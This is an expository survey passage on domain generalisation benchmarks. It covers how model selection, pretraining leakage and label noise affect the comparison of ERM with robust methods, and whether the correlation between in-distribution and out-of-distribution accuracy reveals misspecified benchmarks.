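Colored MNIST also has the clearest change in ranking. IRM and ERM tie at about 52% under training-domain validation, but with the oracle, IRM reaches 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. Hyperparameters that make a model ignore colour lower its accuracy wherever colour still helps, so validation on such domains favours other hyperparameters. IRM can find a better model here, but a user without test-domain data would not know which one it was.

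Group DRO has the lowest average accuracy under training-domain validation, mainly because of DomainNet, where it scored 33.7% against ERM's 41.2%. But DomainBed tests on a domain absent from training, and Group DRO's uncertainty set contains only mixtures of the training domains. Mixtures of photographs, paintings and cartoons, for example, do not include sketches. Giving more weight to the hardest training domain helps only if that domain resembles the test domain.

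### Why tuned ERM did so well

ERM in DomainBed also outperformed the best published results on four datasets, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect the reasons were a larger network (ResNet-50, where most earlier work used ResNet-18), strong data augmentation, careful tuning and, on the rotated digits, more training data. Augmentation can imitate some of the differences between domains because it creates altered copies of the training images, for instance in grey or with different colours.

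The size of the network alone can matter more than the choice of method. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Han Yu and colleagues tested ERM on Office-Home, which contains everyday objects in four styles. ERM scored 58.5% with ResNet-18 and 65.5% with ResNet-50, so a specialised method on the larger network could easily have beaten ERM on the smaller one without contributing anything. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave all nine methods the same network and tuning budget, the specialised ones gained no clear lead. They do not claim to have refuted the earlier papers, since those methods might also gain from better training.

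### Does holding out a domain help?

Leave-one-domain-out validation usually chose worse models in DomainBed than training-domain validation did, although it looks like the most realistic rule. Zaveri (2026) tried combining the two in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*. The combined rule keeps the 16 of 64 hyperparameter settings with the best training-domain validation scores. It then picks the setting with the highest score after subtracting the standard deviation of accuracy across left-out domains from the average, which favours settings that work evenly.

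Zaveri developed the rule on two datasets, froze it, and tested it on Terra Incognita and SVIRO, a set of car-interior images with ten domains. The average gain over plain training-domain validation was 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 1.0. The rule did worse on nine of the 14 test domains, although its choice always scored better on left-out domains.

One possible reason is that each validation model trains on one fewer domain than the final model, so it may need different hyperparameters. Another possible reason is noise, since in 11 of the 14 cases, which rule did better depended on the random seed of the final training run.

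### Pretrained weights that already cover the test domain

Nearly all these models start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so test domains that consist of photographs may not really be unseen.

Yu and colleagues checked this by comparing ERM that updates only the network's last layer, keeping the pretrained features, with ERM that updates the whole network and so makes more use of the training domains. On Office-Home, updating only the last layer gave higher accuracy (67.9% against 65.5%). On PACS, it did slightly better when the test domain was photographs (97.7% against 97.4%) but far worse on sketches (45.9% against 77.1%). In most cases, the more a domain resembled ImageNet, the better updating only the last layer did relative to updating the whole network.

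This doesn't prove that ImageNet contains the test images, because full training can also damage useful features. But for domains like these, the score depends largely on how well a method preserves the pretrained features. When Yu and colleagues switched to self-supervised weights, trained on images without class labels, full training again did better on Office-Home, by 57.3% to 43.4%.

They therefore recommend starting from self-supervised or random weights. They also recommend testing each trained model on several domains, because a researcher who secretly tunes on the test data gains less when the same setting must be used for all of them. On one group of three domains, oracle selection raised accuracy by 1.26 points when done separately for each domain and by 0.72 points when one choice was used for all three.

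Under the new protocol with ResNet-50, Fishr, which aligns gradients across domains, fell from third to eighth of ten methods. RSC, which hides the features a network relies on most, rose from seventh to second, and ERM stayed sixth. But ranks exaggerate some of these changes. In a further comparison with a vision transformer, a different kind of network, the methods in second to ninth place were within 0.8 points of each other. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over part of its training, came first in all three comparisons, 2.0 to 3.3 points ahead of ERM.

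The problem grows with the pretraining data. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) studied CLIP, a model trained to match web images with their captions. They found at least 16 million drawings, paintings and similar pictures in a collection of 200 million such images. Earlier work had removed near-copies of the test images from the training data, with little effect on CLIP's accuracy. But when Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on 57 million natural images only, it did noticeably worse on drawings and paintings. Removing near-copies is therefore not enough to make a domain unseen.

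### Separating the images that CLIP already understands

A researcher who wants to use CLIP anyway can split the test data by what the model knew beforehand. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, did this with five DomainBed datasets. Before any further training, they computed an alignment score for each test image $I$ and a caption $T$ naming its true class, such as "a photo of a dog":

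$$a(I,T)=\frac{\langle f_I(I),f_T(T)\rangle}{\|f_I(I)\|\,\|f_T(T)\|}$$

Here $f_I$ and $f_T$ turn the image and the caption into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. Teterwak and colleagues discarded images scoring below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, which often contained the class name as text. They split the rest at 0.21, where accuracy began to rise noticeably. Images above 0.21 form DomainBed-IP ("in-pretraining"), and those below form DomainBed-OOP ("out-of-pretraining"). All methods trained on the complete datasets, so the columns differ only in their test images.

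| Method | All test images | DomainBed-IP | DomainBed-OOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| MIRO | 75.0 | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| MPA | 73.6 | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| MIRO + MPA | 77.7 | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| Training that includes the test domain | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

MIRO and CLIPood keep the model close to its pretrained state, and MPA averages weights during training. On the well-aligned images, CLIPood closes about two thirds of the gap between ERM and a model trained on the test domain, compared with about a third on the poorly aligned images. MIRO is ahead of MPA on DomainBed-IP but slightly behind on DomainBed-OOP, so the split can also change which method ranks higher.

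Scores on DomainBed-OOP are low partly because the split uses the true labels to select images that CLIP handles poorly. Some wrong labels probably remain, but the model trained on the test domain classifies 75.8% of these images correctly, so most of them are solvable.

In the table, ERM also scores lower than CLIP with no further training. Teterwak and colleagues used each method's recommended hyperparameters without searching for new ones, so better tuning might help ERM, as it did in DomainBed. Still, ERM trails CLIPood by 12.6 points, a much wider gap than in the near-tie of 2020. When the starting model has already learned a lot, a method mainly needs to preserve what was learned, and plain ERM has no term for this.

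### Few domains and unstable scores

PACS has four domains, so a method gets only four test results, each from a model with different training data. If accuracy is lower on sketches than on photographs, the cause may be the sketches themselves or their removal from the training data. In *NICO++* (2023), Zhang, He and colleagues argue that leaving out one domain at a time is a compromise forced by small datasets. They collected over 230,000 photographs of 80 kinds of object in ten shared settings, such as grass, water and dim light. In the main experiment, each model is trained on four settings and tested on two others.

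They measured how much accuracy fluctuates for reasons unrelated to the method. The figures below are for ERM, in percentage points. The oracle gain is the improvement from using test data to pick the model.

| Dataset | Standard deviation over last ten epochs | Standard deviation over three seeds | Oracle gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.96 | 0.82 | 2.66 |
| VLCS | 0.83 | 0.58 | 3.59 |
| Office-Home | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
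| DomainNet | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| NICO++ | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.39 |

On VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, the oracle gain is 3.59 points, while the scores of the nine methods in DomainBed span 2.0 points under training-domain validation. A researcher who chose hyperparameters using the test data could therefore make almost any of the nine rank first. The oracle gain is much smaller on NICO++, so a modest lead there means more. The best method on NICO++, which averages the weights within each training run and combines several runs, scored 79.2%, compared with 77.4% for ERM and 89.3% for models trained on the test settings.

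Zhang and colleagues attribute the stability to low concept shift, meaning that the rule linking images to labels hardly changes between settings. The size of the dataset may also contribute. But a benchmark with little concept shift cannot show how well methods perform when that rule changes. NICO++ also consists of photographs, so it is exposed to the leakage from ImageNet that Yu and colleagues describe.

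### Diversity shift and correlation shift

An average over datasets can hide opposite effects if the datasets contain different kinds of shift. Ye, Li and colleagues, in *OoD-Bench* (2022), measure the two kinds introduced earlier: diversity shift, which involves features that one distribution lacks, and correlation shift, which changes the link between shared features and labels. They consider features $z$ that do not determine the label, such as the colour of a digit. Let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test distributions, $S$ the feature values that occur in only one of them, and $T$ those that occur in both. Then

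$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_S|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_T\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Both quantities run from 0 to 1. Suppose half the digits are red and half green, and red digits are "high" 90% of the time in training but 10% of the time at test time. The correlation shift is then 0.8 and the diversity shift is 0. If all the test digits were blue instead, the diversity shift would be 1 and the correlation shift 0.

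Ye and colleagues estimated diversity shift and correlation shift on real datasets by training a network to distinguish test examples from training examples and comparing the features it used. Most datasets had mainly one kind of shift. They then compared ERM with 15 methods on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. A method gained a point for each dataset where its accuracy exceeded ERM's by more than ERM's standard error, and lost a point for each where it fell below ERM's by more than that.

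| Method | Diversity shift (4 datasets) | Correlation shift (3 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet | +1 | −2 |
| ERM | 0 | 0 |
| VREx | −1 | +1 |
| Group DRO | −1 | +1 |

These five are the only methods with a positive score on either kind of shift, and each has a negative score on the other. This is consistent with the idea that a method can suit one kind of shift and not the other, but the scores are crude. MMD earned a point on PACS for an accuracy of 81.7% against ERM's 81.5%. Group DRO's advantage under correlation shift comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where its accuracy was 32.5% and ERM's was 29.9%, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

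The kind of shift is also confounded with the selection rule. Ye and colleagues used training-domain validation for three of the four diversity-shift datasets, but they used the test domain for Colored MNIST and CelebA because training-domain validation rewards spurious correlations. In DomainBed, however, IRM's large lead on Colored MNIST appeared only with test-domain selection, so VREx's and Group DRO's points on that dataset might also depend on it.

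### What "ERM is as good as anything" follows from

DomainBed's results show only that eight specialised methods did not clearly beat ERM in average accuracy on its image datasets when all methods used the same ImageNet-pretrained networks and tuning budget. According to Salaudeen and colleagues, these datasets mostly lack harmful spurious correlations.

ERM may still do worse than other methods in the worst domain. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example with two models. One has an error rate of 30% in every domain, and the other has 0% in half of them and 50% in the rest. ERM picks the second because its average error is 25%, and a benchmark that averages over test domains would also rank it higher. Someone deploying the model in a single unknown domain may well prefer the first.

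The claim also does not extend to tasks where the right label depends on the domain, as when the same vibration is normal in one machine and a sign of damage in another. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that ERM on pooled data is suboptimal in this setting and that a version of ERM that uses information about the domain can do strictly better.

Results on other data are also less favourable to ERM. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* applied a DomainBed-style protocol to combinations of video, sound, text and machine vibrations, and described the gains of specialised methods as marginal. Yet one of them, MOOSA, had higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten comparisons that used several training domains, by 1.0 to 8.3 points. The largest gain was in diagnosing motor faults, where MOOSA scored 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. Another method, MBCD,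 was among the best at recognising actions in kitchen videos but the worst at diagnosing motor faults.

The meaning of "ERM" has also changed. *ERM++* (2023) keeps the ordinary loss but improves the training procedure, and with a vision transformer it outperforms DomainBed's 2020 ERM baseline by 15%. A new method that beats the 2020 baseline may therefore still perform worse than a well-trained ERM model.

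Finally, equal accuracy does not mean that methods fail for the same reason. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022), divide the test error into four parts:

$$e=e_0+(e_1-e_0)+(e_2-e_1)+(e_3-e_2)$$

Here $e_0$ is the error on the training domains, and $e_1$ is the lowest test error that any final classifier could reach on the network's features. The error $e_2$ is what remains if one classifier must serve both training and test domains, and $e_3$ is the actual test error. A large second part means the features fail in the new domain. A large last part means the features are good enough but training produced the wrong classifier. On Colored MNIST, most methods made their features similar across the training domains only. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, making features more similar across all domains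 made them less useful in the new one.

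## Benchmarks where ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

DomainBed's specialised methods may have failed to outperform ERM because most of its datasets contain no shift that those methods could fix. One clue is that OOD accuracy closely follows ID accuracy. If models rank nearly the same on new domains as on a random held-out split, a robust method that gives up some ID accuracy will usually look worse on both.

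### Thousands of models near a line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on ID test data against its accuracy on OOD test data. For many shifts, the points fell close to a straight line. The R² in the table is the share of the variation in OOD performance that the line accounts for.

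| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a remake of the dataset | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another collection | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a remake of the test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
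| iWildCam (wildlife photographs), pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10.2, changing the hyperparameters, stopping earlier or training on as little as 1% of the data changed the models' accuracy but kept them on the same line. The pattern can also hold for worst-group metrics, as it does on FMoW, where the OOD score is worst-group accuracy.

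The lines are straight only after a change of scale. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight trend on ordinary axes would eventually have to bend. Miller and colleagues therefore apply the probit transform Φ⁻¹, which is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It maps 50% to 0, 84.1% to 1 and 97.7% to 2, and stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, covers about ten times the distance of going from 60% to 61%.

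They also offer a simple theory. Suppose the two classes are round clouds of points in d dimensions. A shift multiplies the distance between their centres by α and their width by γ, and also moves the centres apart or together along a random direction. For a linear classifier,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}})$$

with an error that shrinks as 1/√d. If α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model with 90% ID accuracy should have about 81.5% OOD accuracy, and one with 95% should have 87.5%.

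The proof requires the random direction to be independent of the models. In a high-dimensional space, such a direction is almost at right angles to whatever a classifier relies on, so it hardly affects any of the models. Miller and colleagues note that the relationship can break down if an adversary chooses the direction after seeing the models. Reversing a spurious correlation can also break the relationship, because it changes something the models have learned to use.

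Some of the paper's own results did not fit the pattern. On Camelyon17, the tissue images from different hospitals, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% (chance level) to 95%. Adding the same amount of random noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images gave an R² of only 0.44. When the noise had the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93, as the theory predicts.

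### What the line means for robust methods

The line is a baseline for judging robust methods. In the example with slope 0.7, a model with 88% ID accuracy should reach 79.5% OOD. A robust method with 88% ID and 83% OOD accuracy is 3.5 points above the line, a distance that researchers call effective robustness. A method with 95% ID and 87.5% OOD accuracy has a higher OOD score but no effective robustness, because an ordinarily trained model with 95% ID accuracy would be expected to reach the same OOD accuracy.

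Many readers took the simpler lesson that improving ordinary accuracy is enough. Miller and colleagues wrote that a reliable correlation could let developers focus on a single metric, but they left open whether raising ID accuracy was the best or only way to raise OOD accuracy. In a later large study, Wenzel and others went further, advising practitioners who want robustness to concentrate on reducing ID error. That advice is sound only if the correlation stays positive, including among the best models.

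### Datasets where the line slopes down

The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy can be negative on real data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) showed this on Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that differed only in their pretraining seed, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten seeds for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 ERM models. Within most of the ten groups, longer training raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy.

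The ERM models covered only a narrow range of ID accuracies, so they also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty when two layers responded to the same features. The decline in OOD accuracy was obvious in these more varied models. It often came after both accuracies had risen, which suggests that OOD accuracy peaks and then falls as the model fits the training hospitals too closely.

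A poor choice of models can hide the inverse pattern. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten groups together, using only the ERM models trained for ten epochs, the points formed a vertical line, with nearly equal ID accuracies and widely varying OOD accuracies. Wenzel and others had reported this shape for the same dataset and found no trade-off.

Model selection can hide the trade-off in the same way. If a researcher keeps only the models with the highest ID accuracy, as in training-domain validation, the results omit models with better OOD accuracy and slightly lower ID accuracy. Teney and colleagues make this criticism of a comparison in which modern network designs beat domain generalisation methods. The comparison used training-domain validation and a fixed, large number of epochs, so it could not have found a method that improves OOD accuracy but somewhat reduces ID accuracy.

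They also found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds and WildTime-arXiv, which tests classifiers of research papers on papers from later years. On these datasets they trained standard networks with well-known methods, without the penalty that encourages variety. On Waterbirds and WildTime-arXiv, the epochs with the best ID accuracy clearly differed from those with the best OOD accuracy. They concede that they cannot estimate how common such cases are. The trade-off on Camelyon17 is also not inevitable, since methods that use extra knowledge about the task exceed both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy in their experiment.

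### Label noise can turn the line around

Wrong training labels can also produce a negative correlation. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) varied the share of wrong labels in Colored MNIST and trained networks until they fitted every training label, right or wrong. They then tested them on correctly labelled digits whose colours were less closely tied to the labels. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when 0% or 15% of the training labels were wrong, but OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose when 20% or 25% were wrong.

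They explain this by nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the true label. To memorise a picture with a wrong label, a network must find something that distinguishes it from similar pictures with the right one, and irrelevant details will do. On new ID data, these details do little harm. If a shift moves many of them in a direction that hurts the model, the small effects add up. For a linear classifier that uses k nuisance features, Sanyal and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a correctly classified example becomes misclassified with probability at least

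$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right)$$

Here τ and M are the smallest and largest weights on the nuisance features, γ is how far the average shift pushes against those weights, σ is the spread of the shift, and C is the classifier's highest score before the shift. If τ, M and σ are all 1, γ is 0.5 and C is 2, the bound is 36% for 10 nuisance features and 98% for 40. More training data can lower accuracy under shift, because at the same rate of labelling errors a larger dataset contains more errors to memorise.

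An experiment on satellite images supports the idea that memorisation contributes to a negative correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift. Sanyal and colleagues used a version of FMoW with an added spurious correlation between region and label, gave each training image a wrong label with 50% probability, and trained over 400 models in various configurations. The two accuracies were negatively correlated among models that had fitted every wrong label. They were positively correlated among models that had not, for instance because training stopped early, and among models trained on clean labels. The spurious correlation alone was therefore not enough to make the two accuracies negatively correlated.

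### What a test of spurious correlations must contain

Salaudeen and colleagues ask what a positive line between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift implies about the benchmark. They first distinguish stable features, whose relation to the label is the same in training and testing, from spurious features, whose relation to it can change. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of the work, gives the example of collapsed lungs on X-rays. The lung's appearance is a stable feature, while a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, is a spurious one. A model that relies on the tube will miss patients who have not yet been treated.

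The argument has five steps:

1. A benchmark for robustness to spurious correlations should reward models for ignoring spurious features.
2. It does so if the best predictor that uses all features in training has lower OOD accuracy than the best predictor that uses only stable ones. Such a benchmark is well specified.
3. This requires a sufficiently harmful shift in the spurious features.
4. Among the shifts that meet this requirement, those with a perfect positive line between ID and OOD accuracy have measure zero, which means that a shift drawn at random from a continuous range would have probability zero of being one of them.
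5. Most leading OOD datasets have a strong positive line, so they are probably misspecified for this purpose.

For the third step, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) describes two kinds of sufficient change. The spurious correlation can reverse, or its signal can become weak enough relative to the noise.

### Two features in numbers

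An invented example shows how much change is enough. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. A stable feature equals y plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. In training, a spurious feature also equals y plus noise of the same size, independent of the first. In the test data, it equals by plus noise, so b = 1 means no shift, b = 0 means that the feature has become useless, and b = −1 means that the correlation has reversed. A classifier adds the features with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and predicts the sign of the sum. Its accuracy is

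$$\Phi\left(\frac{w_1+b\,w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}}\right)$$

The best classifier for the training distribution weights both features equally. The table compares it with a classifier that ignores the spurious feature and another that gives the stable feature twice as much weight as the spurious one.

| Test data | Stable feature only | Weights 2 to 1 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift (b = 1) | 84.1% | 91.0% | 92.1% |
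| Slightly weaker (b = 0.8) | 84.1% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| Much weaker (b = 0.2) | 84.1% | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| Useless (b = 0) | 84.1% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Reversed (b = −1) | 84.1% | 67.3% | 50.0% |

At b = 0.8, the spurious correlation has shifted, but using it still improves accuracy. A method that removes it would score 5.7 points below ERM, and a reader might conclude that the method had failed. The test becomes well specified when $(1+b)/\sqrt2$ is less than 1, or b is below about 0.41. The correlation therefore has to lose more than half its strength, though it does not have to reverse.

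Even on a well-specified benchmark, a method that only reduces its reliance on a spurious feature can score higher than one that ignores the feature completely. At b = 0.3, the compromise with weights of 2 to 1 scores 84.8%, compared with 84.1% for the stable feature alone and 82.1% for equal weights.

The example also makes the theorem plausible. Every pair of weights lies on the same line only if $w_1+bw_2$ is the same multiple of $w_1+w_2$ for all weights. This requires $b = 1$, which means there is no shift.

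### The audit and the choice of metric

Salaudeen and colleagues examined leading OOD datasets and found that most show accuracy on the line. They took image datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, which also includes the FMoW, iWildCam and Camelyon17 datasets that Miller and colleagues used. They also examined CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, and found that spurious correlations matter for text too. They list the few datasets they consider well specified. For new datasets, they suggest looking for natural interventions, which are events such as a pandemic that change an association without the researcher causing the change.

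Whether ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under shift can depend on the metric. On Waterbirds, the three methods that Sagawa and colleagues tuned ranked in opposite orders by average accuracy and by worst-group accuracy. If the OOD score is worst-group accuracy, the three points slope steeply down, with a correlation of about −0.9. Three methods are too few to establish a trend, but Teney and colleagues also found an inverse pattern on Waterbirds.

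If the OOD score is instead the average over a test set with slightly more minority examples, the slope can be positive. This happened for models A and B in the invented two-group example when the minority share rose only to 15%. The same photographs can therefore make a well-specified or a misspecified benchmark, depending on the metric.

### How much a positive line proves

Measured correlations are never perfect, and a well-specified shift can still produce a quite strong positive correlation if the models differ more in overall quality than in the features they use. For the three classifiers in the table with b = 0, where ignoring the spurious feature gives the best OOD accuracy, the correlation between transformed ID and OOD accuracies is −0.87. We can add three weaker versions of each classifier, with enough random noise in their scores to reduce both transformed accuracies to three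 quarters, a half and a quarter of their original values. The correlation across all twelve models is then +0.80.

The test data are the same, but most of the variation between models now comes from noise that lowers accuracy on both tests. If all twelve models had used the two features in the same proportion, their accuracies would have fallen exactly on a line, even though the shift was well specified. This is a realistic worry because most networks trained with ERM on the same data probably learn similar shortcuts.

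The experiments of Sanyal and colleagues may include a case of this. On Colored MNIST with 15% wrong labels, their networks had ID accuracies of about 84% to 87% but OOD accuracies of only 53% to 55%, on digits that are easy to tell apart by shape. The shift was harmful, yet the line was positive. Memorised labels account for some of the drop, but a classifier using only shape would probably have done much better. A positive line is therefore a reason to suspect a benchmark, especially if some of the plotted models were trained to ignore the spurious feature. Comparing such a model directly with ERM would give better evidence than any correlation.

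*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that a strong positive correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift across a whole test set can hide a large subset of examples on which ordinary accuracy is a poor predictor.

A strong linear fit is also little help in comparing models with similar accuracy. Suppose R² is 0.99 and the OOD accuracies centre on 80%, with most between 63% and 91%. Models near the centre then typically fall about 1.4 points from the line, and the difference between two of them typically varies by about 2 points for reasons that ID accuracy does not explain. The specialised methods in DomainBed were mostly within a point or two of ERM, so a line fitted to both weak and strong models could be almost perfect and still not predict which of these methods would rank first.

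One remedy is to remove the part of the OOD score that ID accuracy predicts and look at what remains. Without this step, a model could look robust across shifts merely because its ID accuracy is high. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applies this remedy to language models. It fits a regression from ID to OOD performance for each shifted test set, then checks whether the residuals on one test set correlate with those on another. A positive correlation is evidence that models that do better than expected under one shift also tend to do so under the other.

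ERM may also compare well with robust methods on DomainBed because those methods fail to remove harmful correlations. According to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), a spurious signal is easier to remove if it is simple and changes strongly between domains, as colour does in Colored MNIST. The shifts in DomainBed-style datasets are often subtle and spread over many features, which can make removal harder. The amount of training data also matters. In the paper's Colored MNIST experiment, a model that saw the digits in grey beat ERM by 13 points with 500 training examples but by only 3 with 2,000. Equal scores for ERM and robust methods can therefore mean that there was no harmful correlation to remove, that the methods could not remove it, or that ERM had enough data to do well without removing it.

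### Negative lines and harmless shifts

A negative correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift needs checking too. In the noisy satellite data, a benchmark designer could easily have attributed the whole decline to the link between region and label, even though stopping training early was enough to make the correlation positive again. A method that resists memorising noisy labels might then score best on a benchmark meant to measure robustness to spurious correlations. Repeating the comparison with corrected labels, or with models that have not fitted every training example, would help to separate the effect of memorisation from that of the spurious correlation.

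Whether to discard benchmarks with a positive line also depends on what they are for. Many of these datasets have natural shifts, such as later satellite images and new camera locations. If ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under those shifts, that is useful to someone who expects similar shifts. Someone who needs to know how well a satellite image classifier will work in a few years has good reason to trust the FMoW results, and no obvious reason to prefer a method that ignores helpful correlations.

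The same results would be poor evidence for a hospital about to change its scanners or treat a different population. The test's designers would need to know which associations could weaken or reverse, and include examples in which they do. But calling a benchmark misspecified doesn't mean that its shift is unrealistic, or that a model that does well on it will fail in use.

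## Searching existing test sets for examples that reverse the ranking

A test set on which OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy may still contain many examples that models with higher ID accuracy get wrong more often. If so, a researcher who needs a well-specified benchmark could search existing data for those examples before collecting more. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen and four co-authors introduce a search method called OODSelect and test it on six well-known datasets.

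### What an average can hide

OOD accuracy is an average over examples that may have little in common. Suppose model A scores 70% and model B 72% on three quarters of a test set, while A scores 95% and B 65% on the remaining quarter. A leads overall by 76% to 70%, although it does worse on three quarters of the examples. Averaging over groups can also hide nonlinear trends. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) plotted models' accuracies on two subpopulations against each other and found a moon-shaped curve. A gain on one subpopulation can therefore come with a large or small gain on the other, depending on the model's position on the curve.

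For each image, *Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) plots how often models classify it correctly against the models' overall accuracy. The curve usually rises or stays flat, but for some images it falls. In one photograph of a Dalmatian, only the more accurate models detect a soccer ball, which leads them to predict a label other than the expected one.

They used such images to build a test set from CINIC-10, where Miller and colleagues had found an almost perfect positive linear trend. They removed every image that a version of CLIP trained on CIFAR-10 got wrong, because many of those have wrong or ambiguous labels. They then trained several small networks and kept the 100 images per class on which accuracy fell most as overall accuracy rose. On these 1,000 images, models' accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points as their CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 60%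 to 80%. The same happened with a type of network not used in the selection.

### From a table of answers to a subset

OODSelect looks for a whole subset at once. It starts from a table Z with a row for each model and a column for each OOD example, where $Z_{ij}$ is 1 if model i classifies example j correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A selection vector s has one entry per example, 1 to keep it and 0 to drop it. The accuracy of model i on the subset is then

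$$a_i(s)=\frac{\sum_j Z_{ij}\,s_j}{\sum_j s_j}$$

The aim is to find the subset of a chosen size S on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with ID accuracy. Nobody could check every subset of thousands of examples, so OODSelect lets each entry of s take any value between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

$$\mathrm{corr}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{ID}}),\ \Phi^{-1}(a(s))\Big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

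The first term is the correlation across models, after the probit transform. The second is a penalty, with strength λ, for selecting too many or too few examples. Gradient descent can miss the best subset, so there may be a larger subset than the one it finds.

An invented case with three models and six examples shows what the search does.

| Model | ID accuracy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | All six | Only 5 and 6 |
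|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% | 0% |
| B | 80% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 100% |

Across all six examples, the models rank A, B, C, as they do on ID data, and the correlation is +1. The correlations use plain accuracies because 0% and 100% have no finite probit value. On examples 5 and 6 alone, the ranking is C, B, A and the correlation is −1. The lowest correlation any subset can reach is −0.87 with three examples, 0 with four and +0.87 with five, so the largest subset with a negative correlation has three examples, half the test set.

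OODSelect scores every model on the same subset, which allows their order to change. CVaR computed on these errors could not have produced the reversal, because it scores each model on its own worst cases.

With only three models, a search can easily find a reversal by luck. The OODSelect team trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, with different architectures, pretraining and hyperparameters. They randomly assigned 60% of the models to selecting the examples, 20% to choosing the search settings and the remaining 20% to measuring the correlation. The chest X-ray result, for instance, comes from about 360 models that had no influence on which X-rays the search picked.

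### How large the subsets are

The team counts a rank correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme scores cannot dominate it. The table shows the largest subset that met this threshold on each test set.

| Test set | Examples | Subset | Correlation, full set / subset | Rank correlation, full set / subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 / −0.46 | 0.84 / −0.32 |
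| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 / −0.96 | 0.90 / −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 / −0.62 | 0.48 / +0.28 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 / −0.33 | 0.61 / −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 / −0.54 | 0.81 / −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 / −0.40 | 0.60 / −0.54 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 / −0.30 | 0.67 / +0.35 |

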